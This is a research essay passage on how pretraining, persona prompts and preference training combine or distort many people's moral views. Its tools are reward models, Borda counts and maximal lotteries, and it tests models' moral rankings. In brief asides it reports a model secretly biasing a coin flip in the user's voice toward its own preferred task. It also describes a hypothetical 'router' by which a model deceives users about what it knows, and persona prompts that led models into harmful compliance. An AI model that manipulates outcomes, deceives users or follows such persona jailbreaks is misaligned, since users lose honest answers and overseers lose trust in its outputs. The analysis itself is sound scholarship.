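A quicker test is to train a model on one trait and see which others it picks up. If training selects whole characters, a model trained on replies that are strict about promises should also pick up the other opinions of people who are strict about them. If training assembles fragments, the model could become strict about promises without adopting those opinions. The bird-name result favors selection, because the model trained on those names also picked up other traits of the century they came from.

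*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a careful design for tests of this kind, although it assigns traits in the prompt rather than through training. A model receives a persona with a high or low appetite for risk, then chooses between two sales regions, where risk matters, and between two phone case colors, where it doesn't. Both choices are necessary because a model that ignored the persona would still pass the color test.

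Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how assigned traits affect answers before and after post-training. In seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they varied 57 attributes, such as age or risk tolerance, one at a time and recorded how much each change shifted the odds between two possible answers.

Post-training seems to change the effects of some persona attributes more than others, rather than making models uniformly more responsive to personas. In the model OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects of 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three task types. Separate multipliers for each combination predicted answers to 45 new questions modestly better than a single multiplier for all of them, removing about 3 percentage points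 more of the total squared effect. These patterns rarely carried over between models. When Zhou and colleagues applied one model's multipliers to another model, adjusting only their overall strength, the borrowed multipliers predicted answers worse than a single multiplier did in 40 of 42 cases.

A trait's effect also depends on the rest of the description. In pretrained models, changing one trait inside a full biography had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. This is roughly what we would expect from selection, since one more fact adds little to what is known about a well-described person. But a single sentence may also just have less effect in a long prompt, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a researcher who finds that "takes promises seriously" makes a model blame Anna can't assume that the phrase will do so in another model or a longer description.

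### Is the Assistant still a mixture?

A defender of the objection can accept all of this and reply that post-training only changes the weights in the mixture formula, which still applies to a narrower range of voices. Marks and colleagues partly agree. They describe training as shifting a distribution over possible Assistants, but they think it goes too far to say that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. In one test, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide which of two tasks it got. It made the coin land on the side of a task it prefers in 88% of trials, and on the side of a harmful task in 1%. In 50 variants of this test, the pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

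Narrowing the mixture also matters more than the reply suggests. Once a single voice has more than half the weight, its answer to every yes-or-no question is the most probable one. With greedy decoding, the model returns all of that voice's judgments, whether the user asks the questions in one conversation or several, and in any order. In the example above, one training example is enough, because it raises person 2's weight to 0.61. The inconsistency across separate conversations disappears, although two other voices remain in the distribution and sampling would still occasionally produce their answers.

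This holds only while the weights stay fixed, and users can change them. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Between 65% and 89% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models got the requests alone. The weights can also shift without such instructions. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or whether AI systems are conscious. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis. A distressed friend who asks about Anna may therefore get a different character's verdict than a lawyer would.

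The variation remains even when the description of the character is fixed. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, treat an instruction to adopt a persona as shifting the probabilities of many narrower states, by an amount that depends on the task. When they gave a model the same description of a responsible professional for every task, its performance improved on some and got worse on others.

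Marks and colleagues also suggest that post-training might teach a model when to switch characters, a mechanism they call a router. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a liar, or it could learn to switch, for that subject only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user, but none of its characters lies. A model could handle Anna's case the same way. If person 2 answers questions about promises, person 3 answers questions about excuses, and either of them answers questions about blame, the result is yes, yes, no. Each character is sincere and has consistent views, but their combined answers match the majority's inconsistent ones.

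## Does training on many raters' judgments aggregate them?

Developers usually shape the Assistant's answers partly with ratings. Many people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model trained on all their choices gives each reply a single score. This looks more like a vote than any other step in training does. A survey, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), goes further and argues that every training objective based on preferences "implicitly defines a collective decision rule".

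### From comparisons to a single score

The reward model is a function r(x,y) that gives a score to reply y to prompt x. To fit it to the raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often raters pick one reply over the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as before, applied to choices instead of tokens.

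The reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the input. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that clears Anna and 40% prefer one that blames her, the best-fitting rewards for the two replies differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A single rater who picked the first reply 60% of the time would produce the same difference. The reward model therefore represents disagreement between people the same way as one person's indecision. But with only two replies, it still preserves the 60/40 split, much as pretraining does.

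### How much of the distribution survives

In the next step, developers train the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier distribution, π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, multiplied by a number β. The best possible trade-off has a known formula:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

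Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the earlier model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first answer scores 1 point higher. With β = 10, training barely changes the first answer's probability, raising it to 0.62. With β = 1 it rises to 0.80, and with β = 0.1 to over 0.9999. If the second answer scores 1 point higher instead, its probability rises to 0.64 with β = 1 and again to almost 1 with β = 0.1. When β is small, the earlier distribution therefore has almost no effect on the result.

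A small β also exaggerates the raters' majority. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41. If the earlier model assigned both answers equal probability, the trained model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters' share, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. This resembles lowering the temperature, but the sharpening is part of the trained model, so it remains when a user samples at a temperature of 1.

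Because the formula multiplies probabilities, it is closer to logarithmic pooling than to averaging. A reply that had zero probability before this stage still has zero probability afterwards, whatever the raters think of it. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows why training on ratings can either preserve a distribution or destroy it, depending largely on β and on how far apart the scores are.

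### Three rules for the same raters

With three or more replies, the fitted scores can depart from the majority's view. Suppose raters compare three replies to the question about Anna:

- A: she isn't to blame.
- B: she is partly to blame.
- C: she is to blame.

60% of the raters rank A over B over C. The other 40% rank B over C over A. Three rules give three different results:

| Rule | A | B | C |
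|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Highest fitted reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under random dictatorship, each option's probability is the share of raters who rank it first. An ideal pretrained model would produce the same probabilities if the raters had written its training text, each stating their favorite.

The reward model gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare every pair equally often, the scores rank replies by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer a reply to each of the others. A averages 60%, because 60% of raters prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B averages 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and 100% prefer it to C. C averages 20%. The more familiar version of the rule, in which each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, produces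 the same ranking.

The proof uses the point at which the loss is lowest. There, raising or lowering any reply's score slightly makes no difference, and this happens only if the share of comparisons that the model expects the reply to win equals the share it really wins. The model has just one number per reply with which to match these shares, and a higher number always means more expected wins. So the reply with the highest average share has to get the highest score. For Anna's raters, the best scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and the individual predictions are quite far off:

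| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model's two predictions for A add up to 120%, as A's two real results do, and the totals for B and C also match. But the model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A. The raters don't hold these preferences in the proportions that the scores describe, so the scores are a merged view of the raters' opinions, not a record of them.

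Whether the trained model then gives that merged view depends on β. If we start from the earlier distribution of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A still comes first at β = 1, with a probability of 0.53. At β = 0.1, B comes first, with 0.93. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.75. In this example, a technical setting determines whether Anna gets the verdict that most raters prefer or the one that nobody ranks last.

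The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give any reply any score. Real reward models are networks that have to generalize, so the theorem will describe them only roughly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's warning that raters see only a tiny part of the vast space of possible replies to a prompt, whereas an election has a short list of candidates.

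### What the comparisons leave out

Developers choose which replies the raters compare, and this choice can change which reply scores highest. In Anna's case, B leads because it beats C by a wide margin. If A and B are equally common in the comparisons and C makes up less than a fifth of the replies, A scores highest instead, even with the same raters' judgments.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effect doesn't go away with more data. It shows that direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. In one example, raising a third reply's share from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins.

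Shirali and colleagues also used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. From the answers, they estimated how Republicans, Democrats and everyone else would rank the options. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was each group's second or third choice. When they moderately changed how often each option appeared in the comparisons, a different option came first. They picked the question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but they report similar discrepancies in other surveys.

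The comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, but a minority badly needs the information. Because each comparison records only which reply a customer prefers, the reward model learns to favor replies that leave the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank replies by their average value to people. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters whose choices are somewhat random, and show that a method can partly correct for the problem if the data identify which pairs of comparisons come from the same rater.

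Merging everything into one score isn't the only option. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which reply is more helpful and half which is less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply:

| Reward model | Prompts on which it scored the harmful reply higher |
|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% |
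| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% |
| Trained on both, one score per reply | 25% |
| Trained on both, low end of a range of scores | 13% |

The last reward model gives each reply a distribution of scores, which is wide where the two standards conflict. Judging replies by the low end of their distributions made the model more cautious, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, slightly below the 68% of the model that gives each reply one score. The experiment tested a conflict between two sets of instructions, not between people with different moral views, but it shows that a reward model can represent disagreement and that the developer using it then has to decide openly how to handle it.

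Borda counts also reward strategic lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The 60% who want Anna cleared can get their way by claiming to prefer C, which blames her fully, to B, which blames her partly. B then wins fewer comparisons against C. If a little over a third of this group lie this way, A gets the highest score.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider B's victory a defect, because most raters prefer A to B. They propose replacing the usual training with a method that produces a maximal lottery. In a game where two players each name a reply and a randomly drawn rater picks the better one, a maximal lottery is a way of choosing replies, possibly at random, that no opponent can beat on average. In Anna's case, it is to name A every time, since A beats either alternative 60% to 40%, and any strategy that sometimes names B or C loses to it.

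A reply that beats every other in this way is called a Condorcet winner. Some groups don't have one. If one rater ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The maximal lottery then gives each reply a third of the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that choosing by maximal lottery is the only rule with random outcomes that satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions. They also prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims at a maximal lottery. This method trains a model to do well against any rival model in raters' comparisons.

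They tested these claims on Gemma 2, a small pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, using 2,048 artificial comparisons between the words "red", "blue" and "green". When the simulated raters had the same pattern of preferences as Anna's, standard training gave nearly all the probability to the color in B's position, while a Nash-type method gave nearly all of it to the color in A's. Removing the color in C's position made standard training switch to the majority's favorite. When preferences were cyclical, standard training settled on one arbitrary color, while the Nash-type method gave each color about a third of the probability.

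So the Borda theorem predicts what happens in at least one real network, although a choice between three words is much simpler than a choice between essays about Anna. The experiment can't show that the maximal lottery is the better rule. Under the maximal lottery, a Condorcet winner gets all the probability even if only 51% of raters prefer it to each alternative, and 40% of Anna's raters would get the reply they like least. People who value compromise could prefer B. Because the maximal lottery isn't a random dictatorship, Gibbard's theorem implies that raters can still sometimes gain by lying.

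### One model in place of many lotteries

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a model trained on pooled comparisons has, in one respect, the same effect as a lottery in which each question goes to a randomly drawn rater. This seems to conflict with the discussion above, which suggests that training on ratings forms a collective view.

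They make four main assumptions. Every question is a choice between two answers. Each rater's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, where the list of features is fixed but the weights vary by rater. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, applied to their own utilities. Each question comes up as often in use as in training.

They then define a model's impact as an average over all questions. Each question contributes the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by how far the model's probability of choosing the first answer is above or below one half. Each person's total benefit from the model, compared with a coin flip on every question, depends only on the impact and that person's weights, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if they answer particular questions differently.

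The result follows from the same balance of expected and actual wins as the Borda theorem, so the two are compatible. Anna's raters illustrate both. Suppose all three comparisons come up equally often and a rater values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. If the system draws a rater for each question, that rater can expect 1.6 from A versus B, 1.2 from A versus C and 1 from B versus C, a total of 3.8. The fitted model, which mistakenly predicts 42%, 78% and 82%, gives about 1.42, 1.55 and 0.82, which also add up to 3.8.

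The equivalence holds for totals but not for single answers. If someone asks only whether A or B is right, the lottery gives A with a probability of 60%, and the model gives A with a probability of 42%. Wojtowicz and colleagues claim only equal impact, but readers could easily take the result to mean that the model preserves each rater's judgment.

It also concerns a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This corresponds to β = 1 in the formula above and an earlier model with no preference between the answers. A smaller β sharpens those probabilities, so the model no longer has the same effect as the lottery.

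This difference also explains why Wojtowicz and colleagues find that raters do best by answering honestly, at least when their choices have no randomness, while Siththaranjan and colleagues find an incentive to lie. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, the system answers C more often when choosing between those two, which lowers the total in the example above from 3.8 to 3.2. Lying helps them only when the system uses the scores to pick one winner from all three replies.

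Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, and calculated how each would fare under different methods. Some people would have done better with a coin flip than under pooled training, and the same held for a random dictatorship and for a model that maximized total welfare. The researchers show how to set a minimum for everyone, though this lowers the average somewhat. They also point out that developers who pool ratings already weight people differently through their choice of whom to hire as raters.

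The measure's most important limitation for judging whether models aggregate is that it adds up benefits one question at a time. Drawing a new rater for each of the three original questions about Anna gives inconsistent answers nearly half the time, but the inconsistency doesn't lower anyone's benefit. A model could therefore match the lottery's impact perfectly and still contradict itself as often as the lottery does.

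### Groups that reject one another's answers

Habib and colleagues object to training on pooled preferences for a different reason. They claim that no single policy, meaning a distribution over actions, can satisfy groups with conflicting moral views. Their first proposition, which makes this claim, needs a stronger premise. They assume only that one group accepts an action that another doesn't, but both groups might still accept a third action, such as telling the user that people disagree about Anna.

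For their second proposition, they make the stronger assumption that each of N groups accepts exactly one action, and that no two groups accept the same one. They argue that a policy that maximizes fairness or welfare then gives every action a probability of 1/N, so every group faces a risk that the policy will do something that group finds unacceptable. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and doesn't imply any particular policy.

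Maximizing total approval doesn't select one either. With groups of equal size, every policy has the same total, because any probability one group gains is lost by another. Maximizing the worst-off group's approval does produce the equal split. Under standard training, equal groups of this kind tie in every comparison, so all the scores are equal and the formula with β leaves the earlier model's distribution unchanged.

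Their third proposition allows partial acceptance. Each group values its favorite action at 1 and all others at ε, and is satisfied if the policy's average value reaches a threshold τ. The equal split satisfies no group when the number of groups, N, is greater than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, an equal split between two groups gives each an average value of 0.55, which satisfies both, but with three groups the average falls to 0.4, below the threshold.

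The arithmetic is right, and it describes a real drawback of giving every view a share. But it applies to any distribution of views that a system acts on, including that of a pretrained model that has only retained everyone's views, so we can't use it to tell whether a model has aggregated those views or only represents them. Habib and colleagues' criticism of the data is more relevant here. A rater who has to pick one of two replies can't report that both are acceptable, or that neither is, so the method records a winner even when the rater has no preference. Habib and colleagues recommend letting people approve sets of replies or veto some of them.

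### Preferences and judgment sets

A rater can prefer one reply to another without stating a judgment about Anna, since the preferred reply may just be kinder or better written. If replies that clear her also tend to be more polite, the reward model may score them higher even though most raters think she is to blame. Training on comparisons certainly combines people's preferences between texts, but anyone who calls the result a collective moral verdict has to show that raters chose for moral reasons.

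The theorems about preferences apply directly. When List rewrites rankings as judgments, propositionwise independence becomes the requirement that the group's ranking of two replies depends only on how people compare those two. Reward scores produce a consistent ranking for every combination of raters' opinions, and no single rater dictates it. If all raters prefer one reply to another, that reply ranks higher, at least when raters compare all pairs equally often. By Arrow's theorem, a rule with all these properties can't satisfy independence. The Borda count violates this requirement because removing C changes the order of A and B.

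List and Pettit's theorem becomes relevant when the raters deal with several connected questions. Take the three people from the beginning, who disagree about the promise, the excuse and the blame. Let each compare "yes" with "no" on every question and prefer the answer they agree with. With only two replies, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the higher scores go to "yes", "yes" and "no". If the earlier model finds both answers equally likely, and the reward model can score each question separately, the probabilities of "yes" are:

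| β | p: she broke a promise | q: her absence was avoidable | p and q: she is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The first row is the coherent average that an ideal pretrained model would have. The second row is incoherent, because if p and q each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.6, not 0.2. In this example, any β below 1 produces incoherent probabilities. The incoherence is in the model's own probabilities, whereas decoding can produce inconsistent answers even from coherent ones. Sampling at a temperature of 1/β would restore the first row, because the earlier model gave both answers equal probability, but a user would have to know β to do this.

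A real reward model scores all prompts with one network, and it may learn that the answers are connected. If it does, its score for an answer about blame will depend partly on what raters thought about promises, which violates independence. The calculation applies only if nothing connects the questions.

The majority's inconsistent set of answers can still win when raters compare whole replies, each covering all three questions. There are four candidates: the three people's own sets of answers and the majority's inconsistent set. Suppose each person prefers a reply the more of its answers they agree with. Everyone agrees with two of the three answers in the inconsistent reply, but with only one in each of the other people's replies. So everyone ranks their own reply first and the inconsistent one second. The inconsistent reply therefore beats each of the others by two votes to one, and wins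 under both the Borda count and a maximal lottery. It loses only if the raters notice the contradiction and mark it down.

### Majority labels

Some moral datasets contain judgments instead of comparisons. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a well-known early system trained largely on crowdworkers' judgments about everyday situations. It replied to descriptions of new situations with short verdicts such as "It's wrong".

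When several workers judge the same case, dataset builders often keep only the majority's answer as the correct label. Habib and colleagues note that benchmarks also commonly measure agreement with majority labels, which treats disagreement as noise. In Anna's case, the labels would be "yes" for the promise, "yes" for the excuse and "no" for the blame. A model that learned these inconsistent labels perfectly would be certain of all three, and a model that gave consistent answers would score lower on a benchmark that used them. Training on the workers' separate answers with the same cross-entropy loss would give the coherent probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

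With majority labels, the aggregation happens before training, and the model only learns to reproduce the result. List and Pettit's theorem applies directly to this case if the same workers answer all the connected questions. In crowdsourced data, different workers often answer different questions, so no one supplies a full set of judgments. Labels can then conflict simply because one panel was stricter than another. Most such datasets also consist of separate situations, so inconsistent labels may never arise.

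## Do models' moral answers look like one view, many coherent views, or neither?

If a model's answers reflect one moral view, they should fit a single ranking of acts from worst to least bad, apart from some noise. If they reflect a mixture of many people's views, their probabilities should match what we would get by drawing one person at a time, each with their own coherent ranking. Researchers can test for both patterns, and a model's answers may fit either, both or neither.

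### Two tests

Take three wrongs, breaking a promise (x), lying to a friend (y) and reading someone's diary (z). A model is given two of them at a time and has to pick the worse one. P(x>y) is the probability that it picks x over y as the worse one.

On the one-ranking account, the three acts can be ordered so that the model picks the higher-ranked act in each pair at least half the time. Its choices are then transitive in the sense that if it picks x over y and y over z more than half the time, it picks x over z at least half the time.

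On the mixture account, each voice has its own ranking, and P(x>y) is the combined weight of the voices that rank x above y. Suppose voices with 90% of the weight rank x above y, and voices with 90% of the weight rank y above z. These two groups must share at least 80% of the weight, and every voice in both groups also ranks x above z. So P(x>z) has to be at least 0.8. In general,

P(x>y) + P(y>z) − P(x>z) ≤ 1

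and this has to hold however we rename the three acts. With more than three acts, a mixture has to meet further conditions as well.

| P(x>y) | P(y>z) | P(x>z) | Fits one ranking? | Fits a mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | no | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | no | no |

The first row fits both accounts. It could come from one ranking that the model gets wrong a tenth of the time, or from a mixture that puts a tenth of its weight on the reverse ranking. In the second row, the left side of the inequality is 1.2, so no mixture fits, although the order x, y, z still works as a single ranking.

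The third row shows a majority cycle among consistent voices, like the one among three raters in the previous section. Training on ratings with β = 0.5 can sharpen the third row into the fourth. A model that fits neither account may therefore have started out as a mixture.

### Seven wrongs, two at a time

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran these tests on five widely used assistants, using one-sentence descriptions of wrongs from an existing collection. Each wrong violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one description, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are.

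Wasson and colleagues used people's severity ratings to sort the descriptions into six blocks of seven, from most to least severe. Each model saw all 21 possible pairs in each block twice, with the order swapped the second time. The prompt asked which situation was morally worse and required "1" or "2" as the answer. They read the probabilities of those two tokens instead of sampling answers, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model.

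To test for a mixture, they checked whether a set could be a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven acts. They also ran a stricter version of the one-ranking test, in which the model has to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair. The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed:

| Model | One ranking | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
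| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

At first sight, this favors one view over many. The set-by-set results sharpen the contrast. All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking, so none had the pattern in the third row of the earlier table, which a mixture can produce but a single ranking can't. Another 23 sets fit a ranking but no mixture, and 24 fit neither.

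But a small inconsistency is enough to fail either test. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 fail the mixture test because the sum comes to 1.01, and a set fails the one-ranking test if even one of its 35 triples of acts forms a cycle. The cycles that Wasson and colleagues list make up 39 of 2,100 triples, just under 2%, whereas a model choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them. So within any one set, the answers mostly fit a single ranking.

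However, swapping the positions of the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. Only two combinations, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same ranking both times. In Gemini's fifth block, swapping reversed the order of 20 of the 21 pairs. When a choice reverses this way, the model has favored the same number both times. Yet both of Gemini's rankings for this block pass the one-ranking test. A ranking that passes the test in one presentation may therefore depend more on the positions of the situations than on what happens in them.

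Position doesn't explain every failure. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both cycled among the same three acts, whichever act came first: interrupting a mayor's speech, telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and vowing, as a retired general, never to buy an American product. These acts are hard to rank, and people might well cycle here too.

The objection is about pretrained models, so this study's most important limit here is that it tested only assistants, with reasoning switched off. If the five assistants had passed the mixture test, that would have been some evidence that post-training leaves the mixture intact. They failed, but the pretrained models may still have contained a mixture that post-training sharpened or otherwise distorted. Running the same test on a model before and after post-training, as Kang and colleagues did with ordinary conversation, would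 help to settle this.

Even a perfect pretrained predictor might fail this test, because the test assumes that the weight on each view stays the same across pairs, and each pair is a separate prompt that can change the weights. A failure rules out a fixed mixture of coherent views, but not a mixture whose weights vary with the question.

Wasson and colleagues name other limits. Nobody checked whether the models sort the vignettes by principle and severity the way the human raters did. People also rated the violations of physical care as worse than the violations of loyalty in every block, so a model that ranks them in this order may be responding to severity rather than principle. Models that elaborate before answering sometimes reach a different conclusion from the one their first token suggests.

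### How averaging can create a view

Studies of models' moral views often average the answers to many prompts before looking for a pattern. Wasson and colleagues did the same with their own data, averaging each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. Four of the five models now passed both the one-ranking and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly the same. All four put violations of physical care first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier experiment. Gemini's average fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities did.

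Invented numbers for x, y and z show how this can happen:

| | P(x>y) | P(y>z) | P(x>z) | One ranking? | Mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Positions swapped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | no | no |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.6 | yes | yes |

The answers from neither presentation fit a mixture, and those from the second form a cycle, but their average fits a mixture and has no cycle. Averages tend to be closer to one half, where the inequality is easy to meet. If all the sets being averaged fit a mixture, their average does too, so averaging can create this kind of coherence but can't destroy it.

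Averaging can damage a single ranking, though, as it did for Llama 4. About 3% of triples formed cycles in the model's separate sets, compared with 11 out of 35 (31%) in its average, which is no better than chance. One explanation is that most of the order in the separate sets came from position, so that little remained once averaging the two presentations cancelled that effect.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artifact and write that they match none of the models' separate sets. This is slightly overstated, since GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in both presentations of the fourth block. Averaging over positions is also defensible for a researcher who wants to know which act a model favors, because it cancels out a habit of answering "1". Averaging over the six blocks is harder to defend because their stories differ.

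Averaging over twelve prompts produces a linear pool, with the prompts in place of the members of a group. The pool may be a sensible summary of the model, but the researcher formed it, and no user who asks one question will get an answer from it.

### Do the answers vary as much as people's do?

The tests on rankings measure whether answers fit together, but don't compare them with people's real opinions. Russo and colleagues made that comparison with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma had an average of 32 judgments from commenters. A model had rewritten the stories to remove the forum's jargon, and the researchers discarded any that it could still recognize as coming from the forum.

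The researchers asked each of ten models to judge every dilemma as many times as commenters had, sampling at a temperature of 1. They then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from commenters. If 70% of commenters' verdicts and 95% of a model's verdicts are "acceptable", the gap is 0.25. The GPT models did best among single models, with an average gap of 0.25. Claude models averaged 0.28.

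These models succeeded almost entirely on dilemmas where people agree. When at least 90% of commenters gave the same verdict, the models mostly gave it too. When commenters split almost evenly, the average gap for GPT models rose to 0.34, which is equivalent to giving one verdict about 84% of the time when people are split 50–50. According to Russo and colleagues, even the best models often heavily favored one verdict in such cases, usually "acceptable".

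An ideal pretrained model would reproduce the split among commenters if their opinions resembled those in its training text. The GPT and Claude models are assistants, and their lopsided verdicts could come from training on ratings, which can make a model favor its most likely answer more strongly. The study doesn't compare the models with their pretrained versions, so it can't show that post-training is the cause.

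Two simple attempts to restore the variety had limited success. Giving the model a random age and gender each time, in the proportions found on the forum, did no better than using the plain GPT models. Picking a model at random for each answer reduced the average gap to 0.22, but this method can only add as much variety as there is between the models.

A third method worked much better. Russo and colleagues extracted the moral values that people mention in their explanations and grouped them into 60 types, such as autonomy, honesty and child welfare. For each answer, they then drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often people mention them on that topic, and told the model to judge the dilemma by those values. The average gap fell to 0.08. On the most divisive dilemmas, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05, and on 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

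The content of the instructions seems to matter, because the same procedure with six broad moral categories in place of the 60 values brought no improvement. Without that result, the improvement might be put down to random changes in the instructions, which could make verdicts more varied whatever their content. Any added variety narrows the gap on evenly split dilemmas. The models could evidently still judge in many different ways, but they didn't do so in human proportions until the researchers supplied the proportions. The researchers' prompt thus provided the random choice among viewpoints that a pretrained model is supposed to contain.

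Matching people's verdicts one dilemma at a time still wouldn't prove that a model contains coherent views. A model could match the share of people who give each answer about the promise, the excuse and the blame in Anna's case, but draw each answer from a different person. Russo and colleagues measured how verdicts were distributed, and Wasson and colleagues measured how they fit together. A test of the objection would have to measure both with the same questions.

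### Evidence for coherent values

Other researchers have concluded that models do have something like a consistent set of values. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model saw 100 random combinations of answers to all five questions, each answer on a scale from 0 to 5, and chose the combination it preferred. The combinations changed from round to round, but a model could always get more of what it wanted on one question only by accepting less on others, much as a shopper with a fixed budget has to give up bread to buy more cheese.

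Economists can use such choices to check whether a shopper has stable preferences. If the shopper chooses one basket when another was affordable, and later chooses the second when the first was affordable, no stable preference explains both choices. Seror measured how close each model came to perfect consistency and compared it with 1,000 simulated models that chose at random from the same options. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of their random counterparts.

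If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed by luck, so seven is more than we would expect by chance. But Seror couldn't tell the other 32 from random choice at this level, and a model can pass without being very consistent. One of the seven scored 0.333 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Seror points out that the design lowers the scores, since the 100 options a model is given may not include the one it would choose over all others.

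The estimated ideal answers of the seven models are also close to the middle of the scale. One of them, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, answered 0 to every question when it had a free choice, but its choices in the other rounds implied ideal answers between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored itself in the free round, but it could also have no settled view.

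In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

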